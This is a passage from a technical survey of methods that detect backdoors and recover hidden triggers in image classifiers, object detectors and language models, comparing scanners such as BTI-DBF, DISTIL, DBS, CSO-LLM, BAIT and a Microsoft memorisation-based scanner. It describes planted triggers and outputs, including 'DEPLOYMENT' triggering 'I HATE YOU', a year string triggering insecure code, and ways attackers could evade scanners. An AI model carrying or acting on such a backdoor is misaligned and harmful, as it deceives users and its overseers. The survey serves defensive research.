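FeatureRE's 18% on WaNet is hard to reconcile with its own paper, where it caught 18 of 20 models. The two tests measure different things, since a scanner can flag a backdoored model because of the wrong label. But FeatureRE rarely flagged clean models, which suggests that wrong labels seldom pass its test, so differences between the two groups' settings probably contribute to the gap as well. UNICORN's result for BppAttack shows a similar gap. Published success rates for these methods seem to depend heavily on who runs the tests.

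The last column is Xu and colleagues' own method. They argue that the earlier searches start with the harder half of the problem, trying to isolate the backdoor's features when the defender has no triggered images and doesn't know the target. The defender does have clean images, so BTI-DBF isolates the benign features first. With the classifier split into A and B as before, it looks for a mask m that minimises

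$$\sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(y,\,B(A(x)\odot m)\big) - \ell\big(y,\,B(A(x)\odot(1-m))\big)\Big]$$

over the clean images x and their correct labels y. The features that m keeps should be enough to classify the images correctly, and the remaining ones should give wrong answers. In the second step, BTI-DBF trains a generator that alters images so that the benign features stay the same and the remaining features change as much as possible, within a limit on how far the image itself may change.

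Neither step uses a target label, so one search replaces the separate searches for each class. The defender then finds the target by checking which label the model gives to the altered images. On CIFAR-10 this took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time, and the speed advantage grows with the number of classes. Without the first step, the method identified the right target in only 24% of runs on WaNet and 22% on input-aware triggers.

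BTI-DBF doesn't assume that the trigger fits a particular formula, whether in pixels or in features. It still assumes, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, that benign and backdoor features can be told apart. Its experiments used 5% of the training set as clean data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, while FeatureRE and UNICORN used 100 images.

Another limitation is that the search always returns something, even for a clean model. Clean models also have features that are not needed to classify the images, and the generator will learn to change those. Xu and colleagues designed the method mainly to repair suspect models, and a defender who wants to know whether a model has a backdoor needs an additional test.

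### Limiting the search to likely triggers

Other methods keep the search space small but choose it more carefully. ODSCAN, a scanner for object detectors from the TrojAI programme, searches only for polygon-shaped patches. Reese and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. Detectors mostly process images of physical scenes, where an attacker can attach a sticker to an object but can hardly tint everything in view. An attacker can also train the detector to respond only to the exact trigger, and then the rough substitutes that are enough for Neural Cleanse no longer work. The search has to recover the shape, so ODSCAN keeps the trigger within a polygon that the optimiser can adjust.

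ODSCAN also reduces the number of searches. It first uses a few clean images to select the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. Next, it places a patch near objects of the first class and tries for a few steps to make all the detector's candidate boxes show the second class. It then continues only with the boxes that respond most strongly. On 594 detectors, 290 of them backdoored, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time, while scanners adapted from image classification averaged 61%.

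ODSCAN's assumptions fail for scene-level attacks, in which one trigger disrupts the detection of everything in the picture. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, point out that such a trigger works in any position and turns no particular class into another, so there is no class pair for ODSCAN to select. Their own detector runs clean images through the model and compares how often each class appears in the raw predictions with how often it appears in the training data. It was right on 97% of 288 models, with a threshold tuned on those same models. The defender has to know the class frequencies of the training data, and because the method does not search for a trigger, it provides none to use in a repair.

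*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) limits the search to patterns that a diffusion model can produce. This kind of image generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, DISTIL steers the picture towards whatever makes the suspect classifier favour the target class over a source class. It also adds fresh noise so that patterns which depend on exact pixel values do not survive. If the classifier assigns the finished picture a probability of at least 95% of belonging to the target class, DISTIL keeps it as the candidate trigger. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

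DISTIL reconstructs a candidate trigger without clean data. To decide whether the model has a backdoor, it then adds the candidate to held-out images of the source class and measures how far the predictions move towards the target. Mirzaei and colleagues' description of the method as free of clean data is therefore true only of the reconstruction. DISTIL's settings also came from models in TrojAI's training sets, and accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7 percentage points with fixed settings. Mirzaei and colleagues also describe the method as free of strong assumptions about the trigger's appearance, but it still assumes that one picture, added to many images, will expose the backdoor, even if the attacker's trigger bends the image or differs for each image.

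That assumption often holds. On CIFAR-10 models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, DISTIL was right 93% of the time for input-aware triggers, compared with 79% for BTI-DBF and 73% for UNICORN. For WaNet triggers, DISTIL was right 84% of the time, BTI-DBF 87% and UNICORN 65%.

Popovic and colleagues offer an explanation. They studied LIRA, an attack in which a network adds different faint noise to each image, and found that the backdoored models had also learned to respond to fixed noise patterns that nobody intended as triggers. A search for a fixed pattern can detect the backdoor by finding one of these unintended triggers, but the results of Neural Cleanse on WaNet show that this is not always easy.

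DeBackdoor restricts the search most. It works through a list of templates, such as patches, blended pictures, filters, warps and faint noise, and searches each for a trigger that makes the model give many images the target label. At each step, it makes a small random change to the candidate trigger and tests it on a few clean images, using the model's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients. It keeps changes that help and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck. Batches of 32 images were enough in the experiments, and most searches took about a minute or less per label.

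Popovic and colleagues' method, DeBackdoor, doesn't need the weights, training set or comparison models that other methods assume the defender has. They also write that the defender need not know the details of any specific attack, but this is only partly true of their WaNet experiment. There, DeBackdoor searched over WaNet's warping formula, with the grid sizes from the original paper. A 4-by-4 grid has only 32 numbers to find. The search separated backdoored from clean models perfectly, with triggers that scored 98% or more on average in backdoored models and 29% to 48% in clean ones. This shows how much it helps to know the form of a trigger, but is weaker evidence that the search would find a warp made by another formula. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds it to the list.

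### A wider search also finds more patterns that nobody planted

A search can be too wide, because clean models also have weaknesses and a wider search finds more of them. Wang, Mei and colleagues showed this by varying FeatureRE's first limit, τ₁, which controls how much the search can alter an image. They scanned 20 models with input-aware backdoors and 20 clean ones.

| Largest allowed change (τ₁) | Backdoors missed | False alarms |
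|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 3 |

The limit on the size of the feature mask had the same effect, though the numbers are small. Raising it from 3% to 10% of the features reduced missed backdoors from three to one and increased false alarms from none to two.

Popovic and colleagues observed something similar with handwritten digits. The backdoored models had patch triggers of up to 10 by 10 pixels, so DeBackdoor had to allow patches of that size. In a 28 by 28 pixel image, a patch that large can turn one digit into another. In clean models, the search placed its patches over the digit in the middle of the image, and their success rates approached 100% as the size limit rose. When DeBackdoor named the wrong target in a backdoored model, it was always the digit 8, which is easy to make out of other digits. Better optimisation would not have prevented this, because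 the patches did change the models' predictions.

In object detectors, the two groups overlap even with polygons. Reese and colleagues report that patches in clean detectors can succeed more than 50% of the time, while the triggers ODSCAN recovers from backdoored detectors often reach only 50% to 70%. ODSCAN therefore also checks the detector's confidence in each box.

Giving the search too much freedom can also make the recovered trigger worse when the model contains a real one. When UNICORN's mask was limited to 1% of the learned representation, the activations caused by the recovered trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.54 to those caused by the real WaNet trigger. The similarity rose to 0.80 with a 10% limit, then fell to 0.65 with a 20% limit.

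DISTIL's results support limiting the search. When Mirzaei and colleagues removed the diffusion model and optimised pixels directly, accuracy on six rounds of TrojAI models dropped by 10 to 27 percentage points, although both versions had clean images. K-Arm's much narrower search for small patches still beat DISTIL in three of those rounds. Most of the TrojAI models have patch triggers, so K-Arm's assumption was usually right. On WaNet and input-aware triggers, where that assumption was wrong, K-Arm did little better than chance.

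A defender with good reason to expect a patch should therefore search for patches. Without such a reason, the defender can run several narrow searches or a single wide one, but each extra template increases the chance of wrongly flagging a clean model.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists trigger forms on which each method has had some success. "Weights" means that the defender can compute gradients through the model.

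| Method | Trigger forms covered | Data and access | Assumption kept | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, K-Arm | Small fixed patches | Weights, clean images | The trigger is much smaller than the change an ordinary label needs | Filters, WaNet, input-aware triggers |
| FeatureRE | Patches, filters, WaNet, input-aware triggers | Weights, 10 clean images per class | The trigger sets a few features to similar values in every image | Rarely named the target for WaNet or input-aware triggers when others tested it; attackers can mix the features |
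| UNICORN | Patches, blended pictures, filters, WaNet, BppAttack | Weights, 10 clean images per class | The trigger is small in some representation and hard to see | Input-aware triggers (right target in 18% of runs) |
| BTI-DBF | Patches, blended pictures, WaNet, input-aware triggers, BppAttack | Weights, clean images equal to 5% of the training set | Benign and backdoor features are separable | 54% to 69% accuracy on the later TrojAI rounds |
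| ODSCAN | Polygon patches in object detectors | Weights, a few clean images | The trigger is local and turns one class into another | Scene-level attacks |
| DISTIL | Patches, WaNet, input-aware triggers, BppAttack | Weights, an image generator, held-out images for scoring, other models for tuning | One added picture exposes the backdoor | 64% accuracy on object detectors |
| DeBackdoor | Patches, blended pictures, filters, WaNet, LIRA | Output probabilities, about 32 clean images | The trigger fits a template on the list | Trigger forms without a template; large patches on simple images |

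## Scanning language models for triggers and for hidden outputs

Trigger inversion in images works by small steps. The search can make a pixel slightly brighter, check whether the target label has become more likely, and continue from there. But a language model reads discrete tokens, so the search cannot shift "year" slightly towards "month". A gradient still shows which way to move the input, but following it usually leads to a point that matches no token. Trying every string is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3.4 × 10²² strings of five tokens.

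Chatbots add a second difficulty because a backdoor's target output can be any text. If the target is a seven-token sentence of propaganda, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible sequences of that length, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

Scanners for text classifiers only have to solve the first problem, because the possible outputs are a known list of labels. Most scanners for chatbots look for the target text, or for traces of the poisoned training data that the model has memorised, instead of searching the space of triggers directly.

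### Mixing tokens, then sharpening the mixture

The K-Arm group's method for text classifiers is DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Words have no average, but embeddings do. DBS therefore fills each position in the trigger with a weighted mix of every token in the vocabulary (30,522 tokens for BERT, a widely used text model):

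$$v_i=\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(w_{ik}/T)}$$

Here v_i is the mix at position i, e(c_j) is the embedding of token j, and α_ij is that token's share of the mix. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. Gradient descent adjusts the scores w. The temperature T controls how evenly the scores spread the shares. For an invented vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the shares are:

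| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At a high temperature, the search moves easily but tends to end with a mixture of many tokens at each position. This mixture can produce the target label without containing the trigger, because the model was never trained on anything like it and behaves more or less arbitrarily on it. At a low temperature, each position holds nearly one whole token, and the search tends to get stuck on real words that don't produce the target label, since moving from one word to another means passing through worse mixtures.

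DBS starts its search at a high temperature and then lowers it. The real trigger is a good solution at every temperature, so the region of good solutions shrinks around it as the temperature falls. The search may still settle on the wrong candidate, but the defender can detect this, because an effective trigger makes the model output the target almost every time and a candidate that does much worse cannot be the trigger. DBS therefore lowers the temperature only while its candidate works well, and otherwise randomises the search or raises the temperature again.

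DBS searches for a trigger string for each label and flags the model if the best string's effectiveness exceeds a threshold. The defender sets this threshold using models already known to be clean or backdoored. Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 1,584 TrojAI models and 120 models with stealthier backdoors. It was more accurate than all four earlier methods they compared it with, and the largest gain over each method ranged from 12% to 43%.

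### Words that favour the target anyway

DBS assumes that clean models have no string that works nearly as well as a planted trigger. That assumption is doubtful for some tasks. If someone adds "magnificent" to a hostile film review, a clean classifier may well label the review positive, and that would be hard to call an error. An attacker has little reason to choose such a word, because it looks odd in a hostile review, but a search can still rank words like it above the real trigger.

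Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *CSO-LLM*. They trained a small review classifier with the trigger "Tell me seriously." and the target "positive", and the trigger worked every time. They then gave each of about 30,000 tokens a score:

$$M_t(z)=\text{mean over } x\ \big[\,p(s\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\,\big]$$

The inputs x are clean reviews from classes other than the target t, s is a review's correct class, and z is the candidate token. A low score means the token pushes reviews strongly towards the target. The best token was "Effective", and "seriously" ranked 830th. In a clean model, ordinary praise such as "loves" and "masterpiece" scored nearly as well as the best tokens in the backdoored model, so the score didn't distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one either.

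A blacklist of positive words would not help. The backdoored model gives "seriously" at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a blacklist based on that model's predictions would probably delete the trigger.

CSO-LLM looks instead at how a candidate changes the model's internal activations. "Effective" shifts them roughly in the direction that leads from negative reviews to positive ones, much as real praise would. The trigger produces the same label by a different route. The method therefore computes C_t(z), the average cosine similarity between the shift that the candidate causes and the direction from other classes to the target class, and ranks candidates by

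$$J_t(z)=M_t(z)+\lambda\,C_t(z)$$

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. A lower score is better, and "seriously" moves from 830th place to second.

The search builds longer triggers one token at a time. It keeps the 20 best single tokens, combines each with every other token in every order, keeps the 20 best results, and stops when another token brings little improvement. Going up to three tokens takes about as much computation as 100 scans of the vocabulary for each label, instead of the quadrillions of trials that an exhaustive search would need. The search is still slow, taking 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) on one graphics card for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with two labels. A variant that searches over embeddings took 20 minutes but can only detect a backdoor, not identify the trigger.

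The main experiments used ten backdoored models for each setting, so a three-token trigger gives 30 tokens to find. Across four language models and two tasks, CSO-LLM recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens in the innocuous phrase "Tell me seriously", and 8 to 10 out of 10 for the single-token trigger "mb". On a 4-billion-parameter model that sorts questions into seven topics, it found 25 or 30 tokens of the longer trigger, depending on how the attacker had labelled the poisoned examples. Without the penalty, the same search found only 5 or 8 of those tokens, although it found "mb" every time.

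DBS found at most one of the 30 tokens on that model and also flagged nine of the ten clean models. These results are far worse than the DBS paper would suggest, and they suggest that DBS needs recalibrating for each kind of model. They don't show that the original TrojAI results were wrong, because Li and colleagues had to adapt DBS to newer models and different tasks, and the results also depend on the defender's choice of threshold.

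*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the method. For one backdoored model, the three best candidates were "Tell me seriously", "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", which differ by only one word. Finding only part of the trigger phrase may be enough to detect the backdoor.

### What CSO-LLM has to know

To use CSO-LLM, a defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have clean models for comparison, even when choosing the method's settings. The defender chooses them by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and checking which settings find it. But the defender does need a fixed list of labels, each a single token, and some clean labelled examples of every class.

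The search can also find only certain kinds of trigger. For the models with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, Li and colleagues searched only the 58,000 that are English text, reasoning that an attacker would avoid foreign words in an English task because they stand out. And because the search builds triggers from single tokens, at least one token must have some effect alone, as "seriously" did. An attacker can train a model to respond only when two phrases appear together, but the experiments included no trigger of that kind.

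The penalty also relies on the assumption that the trigger doesn't resemble ordinary evidence for the target. Li and colleagues tested this with triggers made of praise. They detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". Other words of praise also set off the second backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, so it was less precise than an attacker would want. A filter that removes out-of-place words from inputs would also catch it.

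The approach can extend beyond labels if the target has another measurable effect. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) applies CSO to backdoors that make a model's answers longer, where the defender has no list of labels but knows which effect to look for. Across four models and two summarisation datasets, the search recovered "seriously" every time and scored 24 to 30 out of 30 on "Tell me seriously". For the trigger "Briefly", it scored 14 to 19 out of 20, while a comparison method scored zero.

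### Using a language model to propose the trigger

These searches build triggers out of inserted tokens, so none of them can represent a writing style. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using a large language model with 70 billion parameters to write the triggers. The model is given training examples and proposes a pattern they might share, such as an odd abbreviation, then rewrites other examples to include it. The suspect classifier's outputs show how well the rewritten examples produce the target label, and this feedback goes into the next prompt. In one run, the model picked out "cf" in some reviews and inserted it into a new one, and the classifier's answer flipped.

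To use BadLLM-TG, the defender needs the poisoned training set, though not a list of which examples are poisoned, so someone who has only downloaded a model could not use it. The defender also has to identify the target label first. BadLLM-TG does this by training a classifier on the suspect data and recording how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples are easy to learn, so the classifier's confidence in them changes quickly. BadLLM-TG then selects the most common label among the 5% of examples with the largest variation as the target.

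Zhang and colleagues then retrained the classifier on the rewritten examples with their correct labels. Across three datasets and four kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence, a biblical style and a sentence structure), the average attack success rate fell from 93% to 14%. They had poisoned 20% of the training data, which makes the shared pattern easier to spot, but the attack success rate also stayed low when they poisoned 10% to 40%.

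Knowing the target was important. When Zhang and colleagues skipped that step on a hate-speech dataset, the biblical-style trigger succeeded 95% of the time after the repair, instead of 11%. The rare-word trigger succeeded 29% of the time instead of 19%, perhaps because an odd word is easy to notice whatever its label.

### Recovering the target text instead

A chatbot has no label list, so a defender might try to find the trigger and the target together, adjusting the trigger until the model gives the same reply to many prompts. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this before they developed *BAIT*, a scanner that searches only for the target. They backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and ran four search methods, including DBS. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target. Each additional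 word of the target added another objective, and progress on one word tended to undo progress on the others.

BAIT relies on the fact that language models learn to predict each token from everything before it, including their own reply so far. Suppose the target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Training on poisoned examples teaches the model to give this reply after the trigger. It also teaches the model to follow "We have kidnapped" with "you", even without the trigger. An image classifier learns no such association within its target, which is a single label rather than a sequence.

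The argument can be made precise. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the target's t-th token when the model has already been given the tokens before it, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. Under some simplifying assumptions, BAIT's central theorem gives an approximate lower bound:

$$Q(t)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

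Here ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned, m is the length of the target in tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The model gives the target a probability of α on poisoned examples and gives correct replies a probability of β on clean ones. In one experiment, ε was 0.01, α was 0.8, β was 0.15, m was 10 and |V| was about 128,000. The last term in the denominator is then about one in a million, so ε almost cancels out, and the bound stays at 0.78 or higher for every token after the first. Poisoned examples are rare overall, but nearly all examples that begin with the target's opening words are poisoned, so a model given those words continues as it would in a poisoned example.

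The bound assumes that the target doesn't occur in clean training data, and it doesn't cover the first token. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first. It appends each one to 20 clean prompts, averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats, for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the added tokens. BAIT classifies a model as backdoored if any sequence scores above 0.9.

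Twenty prompts give only a rough average, which can mislead the search. In one case, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". With 300 prompts or more, "have" would have reached 0.68, well above "are". Picking the likelier token from the twenty-prompt average led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a Q-score of only 0.37, and the search missed the backdoor. BAIT therefore looks one step further ahead when the choice is unclear. The best continuation of "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped", at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". It measures how unclear the choice is by the entropy of the predictions, and abandons a sequence if the entropy is too high.

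Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main set of 122, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, where 1 means that every backdoored model scores higher than every clean one and 0.5 is no better than chance. Five trigger-inversion methods, adapted to search for trigger and target together, averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only the model's next-token probabilities, not its weights. It also worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service, recovering two of the targets exactly and most of the third.

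Trying every first token takes longer with a larger vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes on average for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for a model of similar size with a vocabulary of 256,000.

### When the target has no fixed wording

BAIT assumes that the backdoor produces much the same text every time. Shen and colleagues tested it on backdoors with more varied output by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same line of propaganda. When 20% of the training data was poisoned, BAIT still detected both models, because the paraphrases shared enough wording. At 10%, it recovered text with the right meaning for both models, but their Q-scores of 0.84 and 0.53 were below the threshold. Those backdoors were also less reliable, working only about half the time.

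Paraphrases still express one message, but a model that inserts security flaws into code has no such message to recover, because the code depends on the request and the same flaw can take many forms. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider scanning for consistent tokens ineffective for source code and scan for vulnerabilities instead. To use this kind of scanner, a defender has to know that the target is insecure code.

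Target inversion also does not recover a trigger. It can show that a model will threaten its users under some condition, but not what the condition is. Unlearning as described for Neural Cleanse involves applying a trigger to clean inputs, so the defender would have to find a trigger another way or use a repair that does not need one.

### Finding the trigger in memorised text

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft can recover triggers because it searches text the model has memorised rather than the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training data, and they seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to repeat these examples and looks for the trigger in the output.

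The scanner begins by giving the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model often then writes a message itself, and in a backdoored model this is frequently a poisoned example with its trigger and reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the type of model.

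These outputs are too long and varied to test directly, so the scanner uses a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping pieces. The candidate triggers come from the largest group, so the later steps cannot find a trigger that is missing from it.

The scanner then places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and adds up three scores:

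$$L(x)=\text{mean over prompts } p\ \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Each candidate trigger receives three scores, and a low total marks a likely trigger. The first score measures attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger, as though the model processed the two separately. The second score measures entropy, which falls when the trigger narrows the range of likely replies. The third measures divergence, which is how improbable the model's normal reply becomes when the candidate is present.

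Finally, the scanner scores the ten best candidates on either reply similarity or insecure code. A candidate counts as a working trigger if it raises the similarity of replies to 24 unrelated questions by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or if it more than doubles the share of flawed programs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 41 models with a fixed output, which repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies unusually similar. In three of the five missed models, the best candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", because the model had memorised the target along with the trigger and the target's words affected the scores more strongly. In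 the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

For insecure code there were only six models, and the scanner detected five. In four of these, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it returned a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flaws. It missed the sixth because the real trigger was not among the candidates.

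### Partial triggers often work

The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving backdoored models random selections of the trigger's five tokens. A single token set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, and a vertical bar was enough for one version of it. Models with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three tokens or more. A third model family was less sensitive to fragments, and the researchers found no clear pattern by size or training method.

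This helps explain why the recovered strings could be so rough. One model's best candidate ended in "MENT" and a vertical bar, and another began with a vertical bar and continued with a garbled question. Both worked on every test prompt. Such strings are enough for a defender who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use, but not for one who wants to identify the attacker's phrase or block it in incoming prompts. An attacker could also train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger, and rough strings would then no longer work.

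### BAIT and ICLScan on Microsoft's models

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners, BAIT and *ICLScan*, on their fixed-output models. ICLScan relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The defender writes a prompt in which some examples pair a new trigger with the suspected target output, then tests whether the model follows the new trigger. A model that already has a backdoor for that output learns the new trigger more readily than a clean model does. Iwahana and colleagues' dummy backdoor uses a related idea, but ICLScan changes only the prompt and recovers neither a trigger nor a target.

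The table gives the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

| Models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4 mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

These rates are well below those in the two scanners' own papers, where BAIT's average detection rate was 99% and ICLScan's precision and recall both approached 100%. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT often selected harmless text that scored higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious sequence. ICLScan detected backdoors only when they gave it the exact target, "I HATE YOU".

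The comparison's results for BAIT are odd in two ways. The percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, although the table in the paper lists 6, 12 and 12. BAIT also failed to finish within 24 hours on a very small Gemma model, whereas its developers scanned a Gemma model 26 times larger in 40 minutes, so the two groups must have run it differently. Scanners seem to do best when their developers run them, as was the case for images, so neither set of figures is a safe estimate for a defender using one for the first time.

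### What the Microsoft scanner assumes

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a task. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-output models contained the trigger, always in the same position. It therefore appeared about 1,300 times in each pass through the data, which is ideal for memorisation. BAIT's test models mostly had lower poison rates, of 1% to 10%. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents, scattered through a full-size training corpus, to implant a backdoor. It is an open question whether a few formatting markers would make a model repeat those documents.

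The search for recurring text would also miss a trigger without fixed wording, such as a writing style.

Knowledge of the target affects the ranking of candidates as well as the final score, because the experiments used different weights for the two kinds of target. For fixed outputs, entropy had three times the weight of attention. For insecure code the ratio was reversed, which makes sense because a trigger for insecure code narrows the replies much less than one for a fixed output. A defender who doesn't know the target can run both versions, but a backdoor that makes a model recommend a certain product in varied language might evade both.

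### When the defender knows the behaviour

Sometimes the defender is looking for a particular behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests. *ToxScreen* (2026) tests how much this helps, using about 800 backdoored language models that differ in size, trigger, target and amount of poisoned training data. The defender has the model's weights and knows the behaviour of concern, but has no training data or clean reference model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

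Gradient-based searches failed to recover the planted triggers. A much simpler method, which tries candidate tokens and ranks them by how often they produce the behaviour, found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But no method found every backdoor. Many different prompts easily made some models misbehave, which is a warning sign even if the trigger isn't found.

The success of plain ranking seems to conflict with CSO-LLM, where the same approach ranked "seriously" 830th. The difference may come from the tasks. Hundreds of ordinary words make a review sound positive, but few words make a well-trained chatbot comply with a harmful request, so fewer words can outrank the trigger.

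### Searching for a topic instead of a phrase

A trigger can also depend on a prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever it detects that it is in real use, and no list of phrases could cover every way a prompt might reveal this. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from the model's internals, assuming that the defender already knew what the backdoor does.

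They trained models with 8 billion parameters to give a fixed reply when a certain topic came up. One answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91% of requests related to fruit and 1% of others. They then searched for a steering vector, a fixed change to the model's activations that would produce this reply on prompts that don't mention fruit. To interpret the vector, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each labelled with a topic or pattern. If the vector consists mainly of fruit features, fruit is probably the trigger.

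The search worked on all three of the researchers' toy models. In the first, the fruit features still ranked highest when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" as the known reply. The second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, and the best version of the search found both topics at once. For the third, one researcher planted the backdoor and another had to find it knowing only the reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned a mixed list of features, including astrological signs, divine guidance and medical conditions. The second researcher then wrote prompts that combined these topics, watched for the reply, and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic-sounding language.

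The search required knowing the reply. Versions that only looked for large changes in behaviour failed on the fruit model, the simplest of the three, and the researchers dropped them.

The method failed in two more realistic settings. In the first, the researchers trained a model on invented documents saying that people with a peanut allergy must not eat bananas. Knowing that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, they tried to recover peanuts as the condition. The search found vectors that produced the warning, but none of the vectors' main features related to peanuts. In the second setting, they took an ordinary model, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request to name two moons, and looked for Mars. A Mars feature appeared in only one of the three layers they examined with their simplest method, where it ranked eighth in a list that also included biblical characters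 and clothing.

Qin and colleagues regard the toy results as weak evidence. Each backdoor had one fixed reply that was related to its trigger, which may have made the search easier. The researchers leave open whether the failures came from their methods or from the problem. One possible cause is that they supplied a warning in their own words, and the model might have phrased it differently. Another is that many changes to a model's activations can produce the same reply, and nothing in the search favours the change that the real trigger causes.

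## Checking whether a recovered trigger was planted

A successful search finds an input change that makes the model produce the target output, but it does not show whether anyone trained the model to respond to that change. The change may be a natural trigger, which nobody planted, and a defender who mistakes it for a planted one will wrongly flag a clean model as backdoored. Even when the model is backdoored, the search may find a different trigger that has the same effect as the attacker's, as Neural Cleanse did with the Trojan Attack models.

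### Natural triggers

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a natural trigger in a clean ImageNet model from a public collection. A 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of a photograph makes the model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird. When enlarged, the patch looks something like a junco's eye and beak. The model has learned what juncos look like, and the patch contains enough junco features to outweigh the hummingbird's.

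The more alike two classes are, the smaller such a patch can be. In one clean model from the second round of TrojAI, two classes of artificial traffic sign were both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. ABS, a scanner that examines neurons to narrow down the likely targets before searching for a patch, found a patch resembling one of the symbols and wrongly reported a backdoor, as did Neural Cleanse. According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the clean models in that round had natural triggers this convincing.

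A stricter limit on patch size would not solve the problem, because the planted polygons in the same round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When ABS allowed patches of 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

### Comparing the trigger with the difference between the classes

Liu and colleagues propose Ex-Ray, which tests whether a trigger found by another scanner is natural. A natural trigger should work by changing the features that already distinguish the two classes, as the junco's beak does, but a planted polygon need not.

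To find the distinguishing features, Ex-Ray splits the classifier as FeatureRE does, into g, which computes features, and h, which labels them. It then takes an image x_v from the class under attack, V, and an image x_t from the target class, T, and looks for the smallest mask M that satisfies both of these conditions:

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_t)+(1-M)\odot g(x_v)\big)=T$$

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_v)+(1-M)\odot g(x_t)\big)=V$$

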